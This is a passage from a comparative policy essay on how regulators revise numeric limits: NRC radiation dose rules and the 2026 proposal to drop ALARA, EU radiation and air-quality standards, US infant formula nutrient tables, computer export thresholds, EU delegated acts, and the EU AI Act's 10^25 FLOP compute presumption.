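The Euratom Treaty sets no interval for reviewing the standards, but the European Commission or a member state can ask for a revision whenever it chooses. The legal duty matters more after the Council has adopted a directive, because each directive has a deadline and the Commission can sue a country that misses it. Enforcement can take years, as it did in Italy, but a government can't simply abandon the work as the NRC did in 2016.

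The Article 31 group gives Europe a standing body of experts who can turn new advice into a draft. The NRC also had experts. Its staff recommended a revision in 2008 and offered a technical basis for one in 2012, but the commissioners rejected the part about the worker limit. The Americans also had a domestic adviser that was less insistent on 20 millisieverts. In 1993 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, chartered by Congress, accepted 50 millisieverts in a single year, provided that a worker's lifetime total in millisieverts stayed below ten times the worker's age. The NRC did not adopt that lifetime cap either.

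Europe's habit of following the ICRP probably mattered more. Each European directive started from the latest ICRP recommendations, so a government that wanted a different figure had to argue for it. Countries that share a market and a workforce also have a practical reason to accept an outside number, since they would otherwise have to negotiate one themselves. The NRC treated ICRP advice as one input among several and expected its staff to show that each change was worth making in the United States.

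American cost rules made it harder to lower the worker limit. The NRC's backfit rule generally requires it to show that a new requirement for an existing reactor would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection. A substantial safety improvement would have been hard to show. According to the NRC, workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit, mainly because of ALARA programmes, so few would have been safer under a limit of 20 mSv. For the same reason, a lower limit would presumably have been cheap for most plants, but the NRC would still have had to rewrite a rule that covers hospitals and laboratories as well as reactors.

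I can't confidently single out one of these explanations, but the burden of proof seems to have mattered more than the type of legal instrument.

European governments had to justify departing from the ICRP's number, whereas in the United States NRC staff had to justify adopting it. A European directive is also easier to pass than its legal rank suggests, because neither the Parliament nor any single government can block it.

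### An order to reconsider both ideas

In Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, including its radiation limits. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", such as requiring nuclear plants to protect people from doses below natural levels. It required the NRC to reconsider both ideas and specifically to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives November 23, 2026, as the deadline for finishing the new rules.

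The NRC had recently considered much the same request, in three petitions it received in February 2015 to stop basing its limits on the linear model. The petitioners wanted to raise the limit for workers to 100 millisieverts a year, raise the limit for the public to match, and abolish ALARA, partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. The NRC rejected the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for the theory, and answered complaints about cost by saying that ALARA requires only reasonable efforts.

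In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations after all. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991. But the NRC did not accept the order's view of the science. It found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for regulatory use, and no scientific agreement on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer.

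A determinate limit might also have backfired on the industry. According to a 2020 analysis cited by the NRC, the threshold for cancer, if there is one, is no higher than 10 millisieverts. A limit below that threshold would be less than a fifth of the current limit for workers.

The NRC instead blamed how its staff and the industry had applied ALARA. It said the test of reasonableness had gradually become an expectation that plants would use any available means of reducing doses. Many plants were spending far more to avoid a given dose than was worthwhile under the NRC's own guidance. The agency concluded that clarifying the word "reasonably" would not permanently solve the problem.

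### The numbers proposed in 2026

The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specified doses trigger specified precautions. Workers who expect to receive more than 1 millisievert a year would still need training, and employers would still have to monitor those who expect more than 5. For other precautions, planned guidance would let a company compare the cost with $5,200 per person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars. If shielding cost $100,000 and saved a work crew 10 person-rem in total, the company could leave it out because it would cost $10,000 per person-rem.

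NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). This is true of the two main annual limits, but the proposal would loosen several numbers around them.

| Number | Current rule or guidance | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's annual limit | 50 millisieverts | Unchanged, but a planned extension could allow up to 100 in one year |
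| Public's annual limit | 1 millisievert; a facility may apply for up to 5 | Unchanged, but with no fixed ceiling on applications |
| Public's dose in any one hour | 0.02 millisieverts | Deleted |
| Public's annual dose from a facility's radioactive emissions to air | 0.1 millisieverts | 0.25 millisieverts |
| Calculated dose from certain reactor accidents | 25 or 63 millisieverts, depending on the accident | 100 millisieverts |
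| Dose to a caregiver of a hospitalised patient | 5 millisieverts | 20 millisieverts per course of treatment |

The extension for workers would let an employer use any part of a worker's dose limits left over from the current year and the previous four. Someone who had received 30 millisieverts in that time could receive another 220 before reaching the five-year total of 250, but no more than 100 in a single year. European law allows a total of 100 over five years. American employers can already expose a worker to twice the annual limit in exceptional cases, subject to a lifetime cap and extra paperwork. None has done so since the NRC created the procedure in 1991, perhaps because the paperwork is too burdensome, as the NRC believes, or because employers have little need for the procedure.

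The NRC adopted its emissions figure of 0.1 millisieverts a year partly so that EPA could find that the NRC's rules left an "ample margin of safety" under the Clean Air Act and did not need to regulate the same facilities. The NRC estimates that 70 years at the proposed figure would add about 9 fatal cancers per 10,000 people exposed, compared with about 4 at the current one. Its estimate for the current figure is the same as in its abandoned 1990 policy, so the proposed change does not reflect a new estimate of the risk. EPA's old studies of 412 facilities give little apparent reason to raise the figure, since none of the facilities exceeded 0.1 millisieverts, but new types of reactor may be different.

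The accident figures are in guidance, so the NRC plans to change them by revising that guidance after it finishes the rule.

### The objections

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model in the same document that removed the duty based on it. The agency can answer that a cost comparison still reduces doses where this is worthwhile, but the planned guidance would require no analysis below 0.25 millisieverts. A plant that found a cheap way to cut a neighbour's dose from 0.2 millisieverts to 0.1 would therefore not have to consider it, although ALARA would require it to.

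The NRC says that its new approach satisfies the international principle of optimisation, although it deletes the words that define that principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines optimisation as finding the level of protection that makes doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC's argument depends on whether fixed triggers and a price per person-rem are a fair way to decide what is reasonable, which they may be if the price is set correctly and companies count all the benefits.

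The NRC also declined to lower the limit for the eye, calling the recent findings preliminary. It noted that the annual limit of 150 millisieverts is less than half the ICRP's new cataract threshold of about 500 millisieverts. But the ICRP applies that threshold to cumulative doses, so a worker who received the annual limit every year would exceed it in the fourth year.

Former EPA officials in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) called the changes "deeply flawed" and wanted the NRC to start again or abandon them. The attorneys general of eleven states, including Illinois and California, also filed *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). The public had about six weeks to respond to the first major revision in 35 years.

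The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, which is awkwardly little for its supporters. Even if the country's 90 or so power reactors received all of it, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The case for the rule largely depends on benefits that the NRC could not quantify and left out of the estimate, such as faster construction of new designs. McDermott reports that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and more benefit for companies building small ones.

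### Political direction and the advantage of loosening

The NRC published its proposal less than 14 months after the president signed the order, but it had taken about nine years to propose a rule based on the scientific recommendations of 1977. The evidence had changed little since the NRC rejected the petitions in 2021. The agency still accepts its 2021 description of what ALARA requires, and commenters were already complaining about excessive spending in 2021. The president's instruction is therefore the most likely reason that the NRC acted when it did.

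The president also gained more control over the procedure. The NRC (2026) told state radiation officials in a letter that its rules now go through White House review under another executive order, and that this affects how and when it consults outsiders. The NRC had been exempt from that review because it is an independent commission.

The rule fell behind schedule despite a presidential deadline. Early in 2026 the NRC planned to publish the proposal on April 30 and the final rule on November 23, but it did not publish the proposal until July 15. That month the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, listed December 31 as the planned date for the final rule, and in September it listed February 17, 2027. Less contentious rules moved faster. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that in October the agency finished a rule letting companies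 support licence applications with data from government test reactors, less than seven months after proposing it. The NRC described this as the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under the order.

Political pressure also had less effect on the main dose limits than on ALARA, the duty to keep doses below those limits as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC refused to raise the general limit for the public, although the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, had recommended a higher one in July 2025. To declare low doses harmless, the agency would have had to explain in court why it no longer accepted its own findings from 2021. Removing ALARA required an argument about costs and clarity, which rested more on the agency's judgment. According to *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026), the Energy Department had already cut mentions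 of ALARA by March.

The direction of the change partly explains the difference in speed. A lower worker limit would have imposed a new duty on every licensee, and the NRC would have had to justify the cost. The 2026 proposal is mostly optional. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* explains that existing licensees may keep their current programmes, so the backfit rule presents little obstacle and few companies have a reason to sue. The people who might receive slightly higher doses are scattered, and most could not tell that they had been affected.

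Restoring ALARA would be harder than removing it. By then some companies would have designed reactors and work schedules around the looser limits, and a future NRC would have to show that making them change was worth the cost, or that the public lacked adequate protection without the change. The European Commission would have trouble loosening its limits at all, because a qualified majority of governments would have to agree to depart from the ICRP's advice.

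## Statutes that let the executive change the number

A legislature that wants to choose a number but expects it to become outdated can write the first figure into a statute and let the executive change it. The Delaney clause and the Clean Air Act's permit triggers didn't give the FDA and EPA this power, so the agencies had to wait for Congress or look for exceptions that courts then rejected.

Executives use some of these powers often and others rarely. American presidents raised a statutory threshold for computer exports five times between January 2000 and March 2002. The FDA, acting for the health secretary, can change the required nutrients in infant formula by ordinary rulemaking, but it did so only in 1985 and 2015. The European Union has a general procedure for such powers, and its treaty limits which numbers a legislature may let the executive change.

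| | Infant formula (US) | Computer exports (US) | Delegated acts (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change the number | The health secretary, usually through the FDA | The President, after consulting several departments | The European Commission |
| What they must consider | Since 2022, new science and foreign standards | Foreign supply, military uses and national security | Whatever the particular law specifies |
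| Special waiting period | None | 180 days after a report to Congress; 60 days since October 2000 | Usually two months, with a possible extension of two more |
| Which lawmakers can stop a change | Congress, by passing a new law or a resolution of disapproval | Congress, by passing a new law | Parliament or the Council, by objecting |

When the American executive uses these powers, the change appears in the regulations and the text of the statute stays the same. The US Code therefore still contains a nutrient table without selenium, which manufacturers have had to include since 2016, and a computer threshold that stopped applying in January 2000.

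### The nutrient table for infant formula

In 1978 an American manufacturer stopped adding salt to two soy formulas, which left them with too little chloride, and babies who drank them became ill. Congress responded with the Infant Formula Act of 1980. The Act's table, in the *Infant formulas* section of the U.S. Code, sets a minimum amount per 100 kilocalories for each of 29 nutrients and a maximum for seven of them. It is illegal to sell a formula that does not provide the required nutrients.

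The secretary of health and human services may use regulations to add or remove nutrients and change their levels. The National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024) explains that the secretary typically acts through the FDA. The Act requires no report to Congress and no special delay, so the main procedural hurdle is notice and comment.

In 1985 the FDA put the requirements into its own regulations, where they remain, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. It added maximums for iron and iodine, then did not change the nutrient levels for 30 years. In June 2015 it added selenium, requiring between 2 and 7 micrograms per 100 kilocalories. The Federal Register rule relied on the secretary's power to revise the table. Experts working for the FDA had recommended a minimum for selenium in 1998, and the requirement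 took effect in June 2016, so the revision took about 18 years.

The delay probably harmed few babies, because manufacturers had begun adding selenium after American nutrition experts recognised it as essential in 1989. The table already allowed this, so no company needed the FDA to act. But a new manufacturer could legally have left selenium out until 2016.

The FDA was also slow to regulate how companies make and test infant formula. Its *Infant Formula Guidance Documents & Regulatory Information* shows that it proposed a rule in July 1996 and published the final version in June 2014, almost 18 years later. Adding a nutrient creates extra work because the statute requires the FDA to make manufacturers test every batch for it.

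Early in 2022 a large factory in Michigan closed over contamination, and American shops ran short of infant formula. That December Congress told the secretary to review the nutrient table "every 4 years as appropriate", taking account of new science and international standards. This review requirement is weak because the secretary can argue that "as appropriate" permits skipping a review, and "may" revise the table afterwards but need not.

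Congress may also have introduced an easily avoidable drafting problem. According to CustomsMobile, which reprints the amendment notes, the new sentence replaced wording that required manufacturers to follow the table "as so revised" by the secretary. A company could now argue that only the printed table binds it. The argument looks weak, because the next paragraph of the statute still lets the secretary revise that table by regulation.

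In *Is It Time to Revise the Current Nutrient Requirements for Infant Formulas*, Abrams and Bergner (2023) asked whether requirements set mainly in 1980 were due for revision. In March 2025 the health department announced what it called the FDA's first comprehensive review of the nutrients since 1998. The FDA asked for scientific evidence in May and took comments until September, but had not proposed new levels by then.

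The European Union sets its nutrient levels for infant formula in a delegated act. A 2013 law gave the Commission a power much like the American health secretary's, but with a deadline of July 2015 for adopting the act. The Commission adopted it that September, following scientific advice from the EU's food safety agency in 2014. The rules applied from February 2020, less than six years after the advice, and made DHA, a fatty acid found in breast milk, compulsory. The American statute's table has no entry for DHA, although many American manufacturers add it.

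### The export threshold for computers

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers because they can help other countries design weapons. For most of the 1990s the Commerce Department itself set the thresholds, which were measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that exporters needed a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994.

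In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. The third tier included China, India, Israel and Russia. Sellers needed a licence to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in those countries, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. Even so, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly got 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military research institute obtained one from Sun Microsystems.

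Congress tightened the system in November 1997 in its annual defence act. According to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, anyone who wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country had to notify the Commerce Department. The department then had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

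The President could change the 2,000 figure after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover the supply of comparable machines from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new number took effect 180 days later. Congress could stop it only by passing another law, which the President could veto.

| Notification threshold | Report to Congress | In force from | Time in force |
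|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS | None; set by Congress | November 1997 | About 26 months |
| 6,500 MTOPS | July 1999 | January 2000 | About 7 months |
| 12,500 MTOPS | February 2000 | August 14, 2000 | About 6 months |
| 28,000 MTOPS | August 30, 2000 | February 26, 2001 | 22 days |
| 85,000 MTOPS | January 19, 2001 | March 20, 2001 | Almost a year |
| 190,000 MTOPS | December 28, 2001 | March 2002 | About 4 years |
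| 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | February 3, 2006 | April 24, 2006 | Several years |

The official reason for the increases was that too many companies were selling fast machines for the government to control them. Federal Register (1999) makes this argument for 6,500 MTOPS, and the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) calls 28,000 a "realistic and enforceable control level". By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the original figure would have covered ordinary office equipment.

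The administration could act without notice and comment because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts foreign affairs. It had also committed in July 1999 to review the computer policy every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). President Clinton's four reports to Congress came between four and seven months apart. President Bush sent his first after 11 months and his second four years later. Because the commitment was only a policy, no court could have held a new president to it.

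The waiting period also made the notification level lag behind the licensing threshold. In August 2000 the administration raised the licensing threshold to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the statutory notification level stayed at 12,500 for another six months. A company selling a 20,000-MTOPS machine to a civilian buyer in China therefore needed no licence, but still had to notify the government and wait ten days for any objection. In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days for future reports. The 28,000 notification level then applied for barely three weeks before the next increase replaced it.

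Congress had also written the number 2,000 into a second provision, which required the Commerce Department to inspect every computer above that level after it reached a third-tier country. The President could not originally change the number in this provision, so Congress had to amend the law in 1999 to make the two numbers change together. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that the department was about 700 inspections behind, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to need controls.

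### What the reports to Congress left out

The statute required the President to justify each new number, but no one was responsible for rejecting a poor justification. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, criticised all six reports sent between 1999 and 2006, but every new threshold took effect. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that the first report did not fully meet the legal requirements.

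GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS most closely. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had requested the increase in a letter. The President's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, industry had already made its case informally.

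The report also barely analyzed what the computers could do for a foreign military. It argued that they would be of limited use to countries without relevant experience, but did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. The State Department accepted some of these criticisms, but replied that the control was failing anyway because countries could get the same power by linking cheaper machines together.

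Clusters of linked computers were a weakness in the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when a single computer needed a licence above 28,000. But officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that they did not match a single powerful machine. The State Department's argument therefore supported a higher threshold but did not show that 190,000 was the right one.

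In 2006 the Defense Department told GAO that listing all potential military uses was impractical, because there were too many and computers changed too fast. That may well be true, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) notes that the President's report had not included this explanation and that officials had not asked Congress to relax the requirement. Lawmakers had 60 days to object, but reports without the required analysis gave them little basis for doing so.

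### Replacing the measure took longer

The threshold changed every few months, but the government kept MTOPS as the measure for more than ten years after experts first questioned it. In November 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. The government replaced it in April 2006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS could make cheap chips look up to twice as capable of scientific work as they were, because it counted the simple operations on short numbers that those chips performed for graphics and sound. MTOPS also did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers at once and were especially useful for some military work.

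The replacement counts calculations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific work often needs, and multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. At a threshold of 0.75 weighted trillion operations per second, a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while other computers needed one only above 2.5 trillion. Officials had also considered counting processors, or measuring memory and the connections between machines, but decided that each alternative was too hard to define or required too much confidential information from manufacturers.

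The new threshold also loosened export controls. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export to countries of concern, with extensive conditions, and GAO found that 28 of them would not have needed a licence under the new threshold.

The President's power to make this change was doubtful. The 1997 statute let him set a new "composite theoretical performance level", the quantity measured in MTOPS, but had no provision for choosing another quantity. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the switch might need approval from Congress. The administration used the same reporting procedure anyway. Exporters were the companies most likely to sue, but they had no reason to because they gained from the change.

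If an agency changes what a threshold measures, opponents could challenge the change in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a power to update an AI law's compute threshold might not let an agency consider anything other than training compute.

Repeated revision had other limits. The export regulations also used a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on how long officials could take to review licence applications. The bureau admitted in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked this figure while raising the main threshold. President Clinton concluded in January 2001 that no meaningful standard existed and that the computer controls should end. He could raise the number but not repeal the system, which the House voted 217 to 207 to keep in May 2003.

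Later changes also depended on other countries, because the United States coordinates its controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on which sensitive goods to restrict. In December 2009 its members agreed to raise the new computer threshold, but according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the President did not report the change to Congress until February 2011. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) records another report in June 2016, and a year later President Trump made the commerce secretary responsible for writing these reports.

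### The European procedure

Delegated acts rest on the EU treaty's *Article 290*, which confines them to "non-essential elements" of a law and makes the law state the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. The Commission then works through the following steps:

1. It consults experts from the member states.
2. It publishes a draft, usually for four weeks, and takes comments from the public.
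3. It adopts the delegated act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council.
4. Either body may object, usually within two months. Either can also extend the period, typically by another two.
5. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act and it takes effect.

An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, currently 361 of 720, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so members of Parliament who abstain or stay away help the Commission. *Delegated Acts and Implementing Measures*, a chapter of one EU law that uses the procedure, provides that an act does not take effect if either body objects. The objector has to give reasons. If both bodies say they will not object, the objection period ends early. Neither can amend the text, but the law may let either revoke the Commission's power.

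Parliament and the Council had no veto over the Commission's secondary rules until 2006, as *A dearth of legislative vetoes* explains, and they have seldom used it since. In 2016 Parliament voted 602 to 4 to reject rules on information for small investors, and the Commission had to revise them. In 2019 the Council blocked rules on how cars exchange safety messages, after many governments complained that the rules favoured Wi-Fi over mobile networks. Objections more often fail. In July 2022, 278 members of Parliament voted against labelling some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable, 75 fewer than were needed to block the measure.

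Lawmakers may influence these acts even though they rarely veto them, because the Commission consults governments before it adopts an act and can drop a number that seems likely to fail. Still, the rule favours revision more than an ordinary legislative vote does, since a new number takes effect unless a majority objects. Article 51(3) of the AI Act applies this procedure to the Act's compute threshold.

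### Which numbers a legislature may give away

The EU's legislature cannot delegate an essential element of a law. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice held that an element is essential if it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. Judges decide for themselves whether an element meets that test, so they could strike down a delegated number even if the legislature explicitly granted the power to set it.

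American law is more permissive. Congress can delegate if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the executive. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Supreme Court has used this test to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

EU lawmakers kept the power to change the limits on fine particles in outdoor air. Their 2008 directive let the Commission revise technical annexes on matters such as monitoring, but expressly barred it from changing the limits. The annual limit was 25 micrograms per cubic metre from 2015, although the World Health Organization had recommended 10 since 2005. The directive also contained a provisional figure of 20 for 2020, subject to a review in 2013, but that review produced no tighter limit.

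In December 2019 the European Commission promised to bring EU air quality standards closer to World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations. It proposed a new directive in October 2022, which Parliament and the Council adopted two years later. The annual limit for fine particles (PM2.5) will fall to 10 micrograms per cubic metre in 2030, 25 years after the WHO recommended that level. The WHO has since lowered its recommendation to 5.

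The legislative procedure explains only a small part of this delay. It took two years, while the limit of 25 had stood for 14 years before the Commission proposed a lower one. EPA took 33 months from announcing its last reconsideration to setting a limit of 9, while the EU took nearly five years from promising a revision to adopting it. The new directive requires the Commission to review the science by the end of 2030 and every five years after that, but Parliament and the Council will still have to approve any new limit.

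The Commission tried to change a different air pollution limit without them. An EU law of 2007 limits diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Cars had to meet the limit in a laboratory, but many emitted several times as much on the road. In 2016 the Commission introduced a road test and multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor" of 2.1 at first, which allowed 168 milligrams, and 1.5 later, which allowed 120.

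The Commission said that portable equipment measured emissions less precisely and that manufacturers needed time to adapt. It used the procedure that preceded Article 290, which had the same restriction on essential elements. Parliament rejected a veto of the measure in February 2016 by 323 votes to 317.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed with them that the emission limit was an essential element and that the factors effectively changed it. The court annulled the factors but kept them in force temporarily so that lawmakers could respond. The US Supreme Court had objected to EPA's Tailoring Rule on similar grounds.

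The Court of Justice overturned the decision in January 2022. It held that the cities could not bring the case, because the Commission's measure did not directly affect their power to restrict traffic. The factors remained in place, but the court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to set them. A national government could have brought the same challenge without having to show that the measure directly affected it.

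The cities had a strong case on the merits, because allowing cars to emit twice the legal limit is hard to describe as a technical detail. But the road test was still an improvement on a laboratory test alone, and the Commission gradually tightened the road limit. Its 2016 measure required annual reviews of the allowance for measurement error. The Commission cut the later factor from 1.5 to 1.43 in 2018, and to 1.1 for new models approved from September 2023, which lowered the road limit for diesel cars to 88 milligrams.

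### Why presidents acted and the FDA waited

The export threshold limited what computer makers could sell, so they lost sales whenever it fell behind the market. They could see the loss, they had an organised lobby, and only the government could change the threshold. A formula maker that wanted to add selenium could do so without waiting for the government to revise the nutrient table, and most of the numbers in that table were minimums that companies could exceed.

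The President's exemption from notice and comment made each increase quicker, but officials also needed a reason to raise a threshold. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) still lists a threshold of 6 MTOPS in the same regulations for countries such as Iran and North Korea, which is about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. In 2006 officials converted that figure into the new measure without raising it substantially. They wanted to block nearly all sales to those countries, so they had no reason to raise the threshold as commercial computers got faster.

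The required reports and waiting periods delayed each increase by two to six months but did not stop presidents from using the power. By comparison, the FDA took 18 years to add selenium. A duty to act seems to have mattered more than these requirements. The Commission revised Europe's infant formula rules under a deadline and lowered its conformity factors under an annual review, while the FDA had neither kind of duty before 2022. But there are few cases, and the Commission also had other reasons to act, including public anger after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015.

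Frequent use of a power can also mean that the executive is listening mainly to the people who ask for changes. Every change to the notification threshold between 2000 and 2006 let companies export more powerful machines without notifying the government. Nobody with a comparable commercial interest was asking for a lower number, and the President's reports kept leaving out the analysis that might have supported one.

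## The EU AI Act's compute presumption and the power to amend it

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires the European Commission to amend that figure when necessary. France asked for a higher figure in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Parliament and the Council had amended large parts of the Act through the full legislative procedure, but the Commission had not used its simpler power to change the figure.

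### How Article 51 classifies a model

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 53, anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and Article 51 sets out which models fall into that category.

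*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to qualify as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Paragraph 2 presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

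*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. An unchanged model can therefore stop meeting the definition if its competitors improve.

Designation lets the Commission apply the systemic-risk rules to models below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Only one of the criteria concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper cites the type of data the model takes in and produces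 as a reason for designation. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they will often have to notify before training ends. With the notification, a developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

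Lawyers can disagree about what a developer has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that high-impact capabilities are not enough, and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it, such as serious harm to public health or safety that could spread widely. The wording of Article 51(1) weighs against this reading, because it classifies any model that meets one of its two conditions. But Article 52 supports it, because it lets a developer escape classification by showing that its model poses no systemic risk, which would make little sense if capabilities alone were decisive.

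The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the extra duties. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, try to make it misbehave, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect it against theft and misuse. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence also loses an exemption from some of the ordinary paperwork. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

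In theory, the 10^25 threshold only shifts the burden of proof. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that it will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives people a definite cutoff. This seems right, since the Act sets no threshold score for benchmarks. A developer below 10^25 therefore has little reason to think that its model is covered, while a developer above it has to persuade the regulator that its model should not be.

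### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. In December 2023 they settled on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which the Commission said captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

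The Act's drafters had therefore set the threshold just below models they already knew. The NRC's threshold of 10 millirem and the FDA's of 1 in a million each came with an estimate of how many people might die at that level. No comparable estimate exists for 10^25 FLOP, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made one.

It is difficult to say whether the threshold is out of date, because that depends on which models it is meant to identify. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it became too low when developers started training with ten times as much compute. The release of more advanced models is not a reason to raise it if the aim is to identify models that could do serious harm, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 could still do so in 2026. The Act's comparative definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, but its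 definition of systemic risk, which refers to actual harms, gives less support.

### What Article 51(3) requires

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". In the aflatoxin case, the words "as he finds necessary" left a similar choice to the FDA. The European text is somewhat stricter because it does not specify that the Commission decides what is necessary. A court could in principle decide whether an amendment is necessary, though EU judges usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions.

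Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leading developers. The Commission could cite the provision for either change.

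It is less clear whether the Commission could replace training compute with another measure. The Commission may amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 contains no number, and may "supplement benchmarks and indicators". In a 2016 case about transport funding, the Court of Justice held that supplementing a law and amending it are different powers. The Commission can clearly raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, and it can probably add a benchmark for identifying capable models.

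If the Commission dropped compute, an opponent could argue that lawmakers had chosen the measure and delegated only its value. The Commission could reply that a threshold includes the quantity being measured as well as the figure, and that a figure for the wrong quantity cannot "reflect the state of the art". That is a reasonable argument, but the opponent could add that the choice of measure is an essential element of the law, which the EU treaty does not let lawmakers delegate. The American government took a similar risk when it replaced the MTOPS measure in 2006, but that change gave nobody a reason to sue. A new measure for AI could give companies a reason to sue by covering some that were previously exempt.

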